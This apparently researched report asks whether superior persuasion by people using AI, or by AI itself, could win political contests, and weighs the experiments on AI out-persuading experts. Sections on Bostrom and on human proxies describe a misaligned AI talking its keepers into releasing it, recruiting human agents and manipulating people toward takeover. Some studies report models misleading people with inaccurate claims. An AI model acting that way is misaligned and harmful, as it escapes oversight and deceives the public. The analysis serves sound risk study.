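# Whether superior persuasion can give one actor a decisive advantage in political and social contests

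## What would it mean to win a contest by persuasion?

Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, without paying or threatening them. Elections, lobbying, advertising and recruitment all depend on it, and people have argued for at least a century about how much power it gives the most skilled persuaders. The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in 1922 that citizens were largely at the mercy of skilled persuaders, because in a democracy they are asked for opinions on matters they never see first-hand. Edward Bernays, one of the founders of public relations, defended propaganda in 1928, arguing that even distorted messages often carry information. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) open *Persuasion*, their survey of the evidence, with this disagreement.

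Some writers on AI risk hold that an actor far better at persuasion than anyone else, whether a person using an AI system or the system itself, could beat every rival without force. This ability is usually called superpersuasion, meaning persuasion clearly stronger than that of the best human persuaders. Writers disagree about how much stronger it has to be to count as superpersuasion, and Beth Barnes's report on the risks of AI persuasion discusses how much stronger it could become. Sceptics answer that people resist persuasion, that rivals persuade back, and that propaganda has rarely won a contest alone.

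Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to a wide audience on 25 October 2023, in a post that shows 3.7 million views in the copy in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, which "may lead to some very strange outcomes". Experiments reported by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, have since supported the persuasion half of the forecast, with AI systems out-persuading expert humans. But the forecast is about the order in which abilities arrive, and it leaves open whether anyone could win a contest with them. The Decoder (2025), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023*, declared that the year had proved Altman right, but the danger it named was "understanding" as a business model for chatbots, and a company could exploit its users in this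 way without defeating any rival.

### What counts as persuasion

DellaVigna and Gentzkow count as persuasive any message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. They exclude money and outright coercion. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use nearly the same boundary. They define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and deciding, in a way the person could in principle resist. This excludes coercion, such as threats, but includes rational persuasion, which uses open argument, manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides, and deception, which plants false beliefs, for example through lies. Some authors reserve the word for honest argument, but that distinction is hard to draw in practice, since a speaker who cites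 only the true facts that suit the case seems to fall on both sides of it.

Much of the disagreement about superpersuasion comes from people defining persuasion more or less broadly. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in the post *levels of superpersuasion*, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." Another post, *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, concludes from an experiment that the most effective form of persuasion is to blackmail or bribe the target and make the offer credible. It therefore considers it trivial that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion, because AI could learn everyone's secrets, fears and desires. The two could both be right, because Caplan's claim is about words, while the post also counts blackmail and bribery as persuasion.

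Blackmail and bribery don't count as persuasion here, because a victory won with secrets or money shows little about an actor's skill with words. A bluffed threat doesn't count either, even though it consists wholly of words, because it works through fear of a consequence. A real actor bent on power would presumably use every means available, but excluding these makes it possible to ask how much persuasion contributed to a victory.

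Caplan also picked an extreme case. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a longtime adviser on evidence that the AI supplies. Its author explicitly does not claim that an AI could make people believe that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that the AI would need to. That seems right for most contests, where the winner needs people to do fairly ordinary things, like voting for someone else or dismissing an official. Proving that nobody can talk Caplan into suicide would not show that people can't be persuaded to do those things.

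### Bostrom's superpower and his decisive strategic advantage

Much of the vocabulary for persuasion as a route to power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter strategically to a very capable AI and calls them superpowers: intelligence amplification (improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation covers psychological modelling, manipulation and rhetoric. An AI with this ability could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into letting it out of an isolated computer, or persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action.

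*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, sets the same bar for all six abilities, which is that the AI must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom's own text sets that bar for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, but a lower one for social manipulation. There he compares the AI's skill with the skills of other agents, including its rivals and the people it wants to influence. This definition already takes into account the audience's resistance and the rivals' efforts, so anyone who grants that an AI has the social manipulation superpower has granted much of what a sceptic disputes.

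Bostrom also does not claim that persuasion alone would win. In his takeover scenario, the AI uses persuasion during a covert phase to escape and to find people who will do physical work for it, and it may then complete the takeover with weapons it has invented. He mentions that the AI could instead hijack political processes or bias information flows, but thinks these methods may be needlessly slow. He is also unsure whether an AI could have some of the superpowers for any significant time without the rest, because building a machine with any one of them seems to him about as hard as building general intelligence.

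Bostrom's suspicion is hard to reconcile with Altman's forecast. If Altman is right, there may be a period in which somebody has extraordinary persuasion but no extraordinary weapons, and would have to win by persuasion alone. If Bostrom is right, an AI that could out-persuade everyone would probably have better options. Both cases assume that greater ability brings power, an assumption questioned by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom expects the relation between a superintelligence and humans to be like that between a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

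Bostrom calls a winning lead a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarises his definition as "technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project with such a lead might then form a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on the situation. A technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

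Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" requires a lead large enough for world domination, which is too high a bar for most political and social contests. This report uses "decisive advantage", without "strategic", to mean a lead large enough to win the contests that matter, such as those for control of a country, a party or a company, and to stop rivals from reversing the result. A movement that wins national office and keeps the opposition from ever returning to power has a decisive advantage, even if it has no power abroad. A landslide victory is not enough if the winner faces the same rivals on equal terms four years later.

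Historical cases seldom isolate the effect of persuasion. In the discussion under Grace's summary, a reader, JoshuaFox, offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of decisive strategic advantage, since each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Other readers pointed to hostage-taking, disease, and the many local rebels who joined the Spanish, wrongly assuming they would keep their favoured position afterwards. Winning over those allies was persuasion, and it may have been indispensable, but smallpox also helped the Spanish, so the case cannot show what recruitment would have achieved without the disease.

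### Who persuades, and whom

The persuader may be a person or group using AI, or an AI pursuing its own ends. Jones and Bergen describe a related division that AI researchers often use, between misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and misalignment, where harm comes about without the user intending any. The two kinds of persuader can also work together. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines an AI that chooses a human proxy, or more realistically several, and helps them take over a nation. It says that quicker paths probably exist, but cites powerful historical figures as proof that this one is open. A friend had objected that there is something like an efficient market for power, because people notice strange events, adapt and push back, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and compromised the next. The historical figures do not fully answer this objection. They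 show that individuals have risen to rule nations, but they are the few who succeeded among many who tried, so it is unclear how much skill explains why they succeeded and others failed.

An AI can be influential without giving any actor an advantage. According to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman was by October 2025 more worried about accidental AI persuasion than intentional takeover. Influence that nobody directs could do a great deal of damage, but no contestant wields it, so none holds the advantage. Grace argues that all the copies of an AI program together might far surpass the rest of humanity and still confer no strategic advantage, because different parties may control different copies. For example, if every campaign rents the same highly persuasive AI, none gains an advantage over the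 others.

What it takes to win also depends on who has to be persuaded. A mass public is hard to reach and slow to move, but small effects on each person can add up. When a few leaders decide, very few minds have to change, but each may have to change a lot, on a matter the leader knows well. The persuader also needs access to them, which other advisers guard. An organisation lies somewhere in between, because its members can be persuaded individually, but its decisions pass through boards, votes and procedures that one convert cannot override.

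### The chain of requirements

Put as an argument, victory by persuasion needs all of the following to hold for one actor, one contest and one set of targets:

1. The message reaches the relevant people and they attend to it (reach).
2. It changes what they believe or want.
3. The change lasts until the moment of decision (persistence).
4. They act on it, by voting, signing, resigning, paying or obeying.
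5. Enough of them act to change the result.
6. The result survives the rivals' answer, including their own persuasion of the same people (counter-persuasion).
7. The winner converts the win into control that rivals cannot later undo.

If any of these seven conditions is not met, the conclusion does not follow. Other routes may remain open. For example, a persuader whom the public ignores may still be able to influence a minister. But an argument about a different target has to meet all seven conditions again.

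The share of votes a campaign changes is the product of its reach, the share of minds it changes, how many of those changes last, and how many lead to action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign reaches 40% of voters, changes the minds of 10% of those, keeps half of them persuaded until polling day, and gets half of the remainder to vote accordingly. It then moves 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.01, or one voter in a hundred. A persuader twice as good at changing minds would move two in a hundred. One who changed every mind it reached would move ten, and further skill would add nothing unless it also increased reach, persistence or action, which it might. Whether one voter in a hundred is enough depends on the margin. In a two-way race, a voter who switches sides changes the gap by two votes, while a supporter who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by one.

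Persuasion can lose much of its effect over time, and the loss is hard to measure. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an experiment by Druckman and Nelson (2003) in which one way of framing a bill raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the effect was 0.41 points, about 58% of the original. But only about half of the participants completed the follow-up, and the later estimate did not differ significantly from zero or from 0.71, so the data are about as consistent with complete decay as with no decay.

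Skill at changing minds may contribute little to survival or lasting control, neither of which can be measured as a share of an audience. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissenting note for Grace's summary, observes that new technologies typically spread through the world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, and rarely leave a small group dominant. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The estimate concerns production in general and does not apply directly to persuasion, but anyone who claims that persuasion gives a lasting advantage has to explain why the persuader's methods would not spread in the same way.

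### Two measures of persuasion

Experiments on attitudes usually yield a percentage-point shift, which is the difference in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who met a persuader and a comparison group who did not. If the averages are 62 and 55, the shift is 7 points. The shift doesn't show how many people changed their views or by how much. A shift of 10 points could come from everyone agreeing slightly more, which might change no votes, or from one person in ten moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

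For behaviour, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate: of the people a message reached who were not already convinced, the share who changed their behaviour because of it. They compare a treatment group T, which had more exposure to the message, with a control group C:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y is the share of a group that adopts the behaviour, e is the share that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would have adopted it with no message. If exposure is random and the rate f, written as a fraction, is constant, each group's adoption is y = y_0 + e × f × (1 − y_0). The first term is the share who would have acted anyway, and the second is the share persuaded from among the rest. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and solving for f gives the formula. When y_0 is unknown, researchers use the control group's y_C instead.

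Suppose a broadcast reaches 20 percentage points more of the people in one town than in another, half of the people already agreed with it, and the vote differs between the towns by 1 point. The persuasion rate is then 0.01 / (0.20 × 0.50), or 10%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give an example in which letters urging people to vote also raise turnout by 1 point, but only 10% of the treatment group received a letter and 80% would have voted anyway. That rate is 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20), or 50%. A 1-point change can therefore come from a mediocre message that reached many people or a very persuasive one that reached few.

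A persuasion rate also gives a rough estimate of what a broadcast would do if it reached more people. If it reached everyone in a town where half already agreed, and the rate stayed at 10%, it would move the vote by 5 points compared with no broadcast. This assumes that the people it hadn't reached before are as easy to persuade as those it had, but people who never tune in often differ from those who do.

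## Does AI now persuade better than skilled people?

AI now persuades better than skilled people in text conversations between strangers. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI models changed people's views on policy more than champion debaters or professional fundraisers did, and raised more money for a charity. Most of the change in views disappeared within months. There is much less evidence about spoken conversation, actions that require large sacrifices, or persuaders the audience already knows.

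A few years ago, AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and those that faced professional debaters could not match them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did better. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave it personal details about its opponents in short online debates. When GPT-4 and its human counterparts were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. A much smaller experiment, described in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), had 33 people pretend to be considering a change such as going vegan or buying an electric car. They found GPT-4 more persuasive than human persuaders, although the humans were better at asking questions. These results did not settle whether AI could persuade better than people who do it for a living.

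### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with support from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They recruited 6,923 participants through the survey platform Prolific, paid them about £12 an hour, and analysed 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. They were randomly assigned a human or AI partner and weren't told which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics, so the percentage-point shift in agreement excludes any effect of chatting with an AI in itself.

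The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders fell into five groups. Ordinary online workers served as a baseline. To find laypeople with a talent for persuasion, the team ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They also chose the policy proposals for everyone by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. Of these 56 debaters, 43 came back later for coaching. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

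| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 more per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
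| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 more per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £10 more per conversation | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI produced an average shift of about 12.9 points across the three experiments. The first four leads in the table compare the humans with that average. The lead over the coached debaters compares them only with AI conversations from the same experiment, where AI did slightly better than its average. Under this stricter same-experiment comparison, AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points.

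AI had roughly one and a half times the effect of elite debaters who had chosen their own topics and stood to win £1,000. These models are superpersuasive, at least in writing, if that only means being clearly better than the best human persuaders anyone has tested. But a shift of 13 points falls far short of being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Still, among participants who opposed the proposal at first, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

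An average for 56 debaters could hide one or two who beat AI, so the researchers estimated each human's effect separately, making 318 estimates in all, with the coached debaters counted twice. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI. This method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, because a persuader with only twenty or so conversations can do well by luck. Estimates without that correction supported the same conclusion, since three humans came out significantly above AI, fewer than the sixteen or so expected by chance alone. It seems more surprising that the humans within a group differed so little from one another once the researchers had allowed for luck.

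Part of AI's lead may come from the chat platform. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. The canvassers also had to persuade in writing, which most of their 10,000 conversations had probably not trained them to do. Everybody was talking to a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people know and trust, such as a friend or a doctor. They also concede that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested.

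### Speed, length and the number of claims

AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers slowed it down. In the first experiment the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. For the second experiment the team added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to about 51 words on average. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the team reset it every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M_t the model's average so far and p_t the share of the planned sample already collected, the limit for day t was

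ℓ_t = (E − p_t × M_t) / (1 − p_t)

For example, a model that averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample would get a new limit of (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

The slowed AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). Its conversations had as many turns as those of the unrestricted AI, so the slowdown did not make it less persuasive by causing people to get bored and leave early.

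Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The AI made about 37 when it could write long messages instantly, and about 12 when it was slowed. They argue that people who hear more claims find the case stronger, feel they have learned more, and change their views more. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed, ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by little more than half as much. People also found the slowed AI more human.

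Across the 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, which included both human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims on a logarithmic scale also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. On that scale, each doubling has the same effect, so going from 20 claims to 40 would add no more persuasion than going from 10 to 20. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

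But the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random. Slowing the AI changed the length of its messages, the wait between them and the number of claims together. The experiment therefore shows that speed and length matter, but it doesn't isolate the number of claims as the reason. Even if the number of claims is the reason, Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a larger number may raise the chance of including an argument that a particular person cares about, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

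The coaching results are hard to explain by the number of claims alone. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Yet with fewer than five claims, they tied with a slowed AI that made about twelve. Either a debater's claim was more persuasive than an AI's, or the debaters also persuaded people in some way that counting claims doesn't measure.

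If the volume of claims persuades people, it matters whether those claims have to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked accuracy with an automated system that extracted each claim and searched the web for evidence. Accurate and inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about equally. Participants hardly noticed the difference, since the correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. This evidence is also correlational, because no persuader was told to say false things. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

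Two earlier studies, published in December 2025, also found that AI persuaded mainly through facts and arguments. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford took this as good news for human rationality, because it meant there were no magic words that could change people's minds. He also expected people to stop trusting models that told them falsehoods. That prediction is more plausible than his conclusion about rationality, which the 2026 findings count against because people responded to what looked like evidence without being able to tell whether it was.

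### Other comparisons between AI and people

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer two-option quiz questions correctly while a human or an AI argued by chat for one of the answers. That answer was assigned at random, so persuaders were sometimes ordered to mislead. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose their answer. The AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got people to choose its answer 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for the humans. Two of the researchers also worked on the debater experiments, but most of the team did not.

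Quiz takers answered 70.2% of questions correctly on their own, 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one. If nobody moved away from the answer a persuader recommended, Claude persuaded about 41% of those who would otherwise have been wrong (12.2 / 29.8) but only about 22% of those who would otherwise have been right (15.1 / 70.2). On the same assumption, the rates for human persuaders were about 26% and 11%. Truth helped persuaders here, perhaps because people partly know the answers to quiz questions and are paid to get them right. Policy proposals have no agreed right answer, and participants lose nothing if they are talked into supporting a bad one.

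Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question. When a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, that person followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. This supports Stafford's point about trust, at least over ten questions in a row with the same partner.

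Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and found no significant overall lead over the humans from their first experiment, although DeepSeek was better at misleading people. They linked Claude's advantage to words that express extreme confidence, such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern, but their AI models used fewer such words than the humans did. Both teams found that a good model can persuade better than paid humans in a chat, but they disagree about why.

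*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the earlier comparisons and found no significant overall difference between AI and people (a standardised difference of 0.02). This conflicts with the debater experiments less than it seems to. Differences in model, conversation design and subject together explained about 82% of the variation between studies, though there were few studies. An average over weak and strong set-ups is a poor guide to the strongest one, and the debater experiments used newer models, in live conversation, with a strategy that had already proved effective.

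AI did worse than human callers in a study of debt collection by telephone, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese lender in the study permanently assigned nearly all overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about 42 dollars) to AI and passed larger ones to humans within six days. After a month, the lender had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount on debts just below the cutoff than on debts just above it, and after a year the gap was still about 5 points. The lender also assigned some larger debts at random to AI for the first few days. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to AI than to a human, and those who promised AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine may not feel binding.

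The AI callers in that study date from around 2021, long before models could hold a fluent conversation, and they spoke with borrowers for less time than humans did, so their performance is a poor measure of current systems. But the idea about promises doesn't depend on fluency. If people feel no obligation towards a machine, even a very articulate one could be at a disadvantage when persuasion requires the other person to keep a promise.

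Participants in the debater experiments did not know they were talking to an AI, and the results may differ when people do know. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that a label made no difference to how persuasive a written message was. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, warned shoppers that their chatbot would promote certain products, which also carried a "Sponsored" label. More than half (55.5%) still chose a sponsored product, only slightly fewer than without the warning. However, Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment on sales calls in which an AI caller's success fell by 80% when it began by disclosing that it was an AI. The newer results seem the better guide, since attitudes to chatbots have probably changed a lot since 2019,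 but both newer studies used text rather than speech.

### From opinions to actions

A persuader who is good at changing opinions may not be as good at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a petition with their real name and email address. Compared with a control group, AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The research team overlaps heavily with the one behind the debater experiments, so this is not an independent check.

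The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Providing information about the issue, the strategy behind AI's success against the debaters, changed opinions most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix all the techniques increased signing most, by 23.7 points.

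These correlations compare versions of the AI with one another, so they don't show that changing someone's mind has no effect on what that person does. They are also very imprecise. With 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. It may be more useful that AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but raised signing mostly among people who did. In an election, the equivalents would be converting opponents and getting supporters to the polls, and evidence that AI can do one doesn't show that it can do the other.

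The fourth debater experiment therefore tested action directly. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. This time the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, because such information had been effective at moving people to act. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6, a lead of 14.7 points, or about 15 pence per person. The AI persuaded more people to donate and got larger donations from those who did. The lead was 10.8 points in the first version of the paper, which Clark reported, so some accounts give that figure.

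AI's lead of more than three to one over professionals, on their own cause, is hard to dismiss, but participants were giving away money that the researchers had given them minutes earlier. Donating part of a £1 windfall is easier than setting up a monthly payment, and much easier than changing one's vote or defying an employer. Signing the petitions required a little more, a real name and an email address. Neither experiment provides much evidence about actions that people would have to defend to their friends.

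### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

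Earlier follow-ups had covered shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 models and 707 issues, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The longer follow-up used different models and participants, so the two results cannot be read as a single decay curve, but together they suggest that the effect keeps shrinking after the first month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments persisted after two weeks and, if anything, grew. That experiment had only about fifty participants, and the two-week result was barely significant.

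The small effect that remained after ten months helps to settle one doubt about all these experiments, that paid participants may just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. An answer given out of politeness would probably not last that long. The follow-up is also evidence against the idea that AI overwhelms people with text and produces only shallow agreement, because AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and about a third of the participants in the policy experiments did not return, though the return rates were similar for people who had talked to AI and to humans.

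How much the decay matters depends on what the persuader wants. A donation or a signature counts once it is made, even if the person later loses interest. A vote has to wait for polling day, when a conversation held ten months earlier would have lost most of its effect. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect durable change in public opinion to remain difficult at scale even with widespread use of AI, partly because most people will still pay little attention to political news. A campaign could try to offset the decay by talking to the same people repeatedly, but it is unknown whether this would sustain the effect, strengthen it or exhaust people's patience. The quiz takers who grew warier of Claude over ten questions are a reason not to assume that repetition would help the persuader.

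## Could persuasion become much stronger than it is now?

Persuasion could probably become somewhat stronger than it was in the 2026 experiments, since researchers have already found training methods and instructions that each add a few points to AI models' persuasive effect. There is no good evidence that it could become strong enough to make most people do things they have a clear reason to refuse. But nobody has shown where the limit is, and several arguments on both sides rest on analogies.

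### From ordinary persuasion to control of behaviour

One scale circulated among writers on AI risk starts below human ability and rises through four levels. The first is an ordinary human persuader, who does about as well as a good car salesman or a friend who really wants something. The second is a charismatic leader, who can give people goals they would never otherwise have had and lead some of them to devote their lives to a cause. The third, hypnotic persuasion, would be much stronger than anything the most persuasive people in history achieved, but would still have limits. It might come from using a leader's skill to make a different appeal to each of millions of people, or from some technique that makes people act out of character for reasons no observer can follow. The fourth is arbitrary control, in which the right words or sounds could make a person do anything they are physically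 capable of.

Only the ordinary level of persuasion has been tested in experiments, and even that evidence is incomplete. AI has beaten professional persuaders in text, but nobody has compared it with a parent whose disappointment the listener would have to live with. Charismatic leaders have existed, but they won over only some people, in particular circumstances, and usually had a party, a church or a press to carry the message. We can't tell from a 14-minute chat about British policy whether an AI could do the same.

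The hypnotic level has even less support. Hypnotists need suggestible, willing subjects, and by general agreement they cannot make those subjects harm themselves or others. The case for arbitrary control relies on analogies. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on neurons, which shows that an outside input can produce a specific brain state, but they had to put light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shine the light directly on it. Artificial neural networks also have adversarial examples, which are innocent-looking inputs that force a particular output. But an attacker can copy a network and try millions of inputs on it, and nobody can do that with another person's brain.

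The scale also mixes strength with reach. Talking to millions of people individually would make a persuader more powerful even if each conversation were no more persuasive than a good salesman's. In an election, that reach might help more than the ability to transform the lives of a few thousand followers.

### Arguments for a high ceiling

Exceptional persuaders succeed with different people. A preacher may convert one listener and repel another who would have followed a union organiser. A system that could imitate both, and tell which would work on each listener, would persuade more people than either. Suppose, for illustration, that three persuaders can each win over 30% of an audience. If their successes are independent, a system that always chose the right one to imitate would win over 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. It would win over only 30% if all three persuaded the same people.

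The argument depends on there being exceptional persuaders whose abilities could be combined, and the debater experiments did not find any. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, within a group, the persuaders' true effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. Perhaps short written conversations leave little room for exceptional talent, or perhaps the most gifted persuaders were running churches and companies and did not take part.

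In her 2021 report on AI persuasion, Beth Barnes argued that the main obstacle to stronger persuasion was a shortage of one-on-one time with people. She found mixed evidence for existing techniques and no clear example of an easy way to influence people on a large scale. But friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than advertisements do, and no campaign could befriend every voter. AI companions, tutors and assistants might come close to doing so, even if they were no more eloquent than people.

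Barnes also described success in terms that could be tested. For "highly competent" persuasion, an experimenter warns a person that the AI may lie and show fake evidence, then lets them talk to it for as long as they like. The AI succeeds if the person has about an even chance of coming away trusting it more than other sources for the next few days. A "moderately competent" companion has months to form an emotional bond, after which it influences the person about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Whoever controls the companion chooses its opinions. A moderately competent assistant gives good answers on everyday matters that its user can check, until the user also relies on it for matters they can't check.

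The assistant seems the most plausible of these, because it doesn't have to be unusually persuasive in any one conversation. But people who trust it with tax forms and recipes would also have to trust it on subjects like immigration policy, and they may well not. Barnes herself thought the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from powerful AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, though she noted that the two overlap.

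### Vigilance and the narrow channel

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in 2020 that people are much less gullible than those who fear propaganda assume. He reasoned that natural selection favoured people who looked for signs that a speaker was untrustworthy or did not have their interests at heart, because anyone who believed everything they heard would have been easy to exploit. Vigilant people still make mistakes, but a persuader can't count on those mistakes. This would help explain why marketing and propaganda usually have small effects.

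Vigilance is a good reason to doubt that a stranger could talk someone into disaster in ten minutes, and Barnes accepts the same evolutionary argument for short conversations with untrusted parties. Vigilance is a weaker objection to the companions and assistants Barnes describes, because even a vigilant person would come to trust a source that had been right for years. Participants in the debater experiments could barely tell a stranger's accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which is also hard to reconcile with vigilance. But they lost nothing by agreeing with a stranger about policy, and people are presumably more careful when a mistake would harm them.

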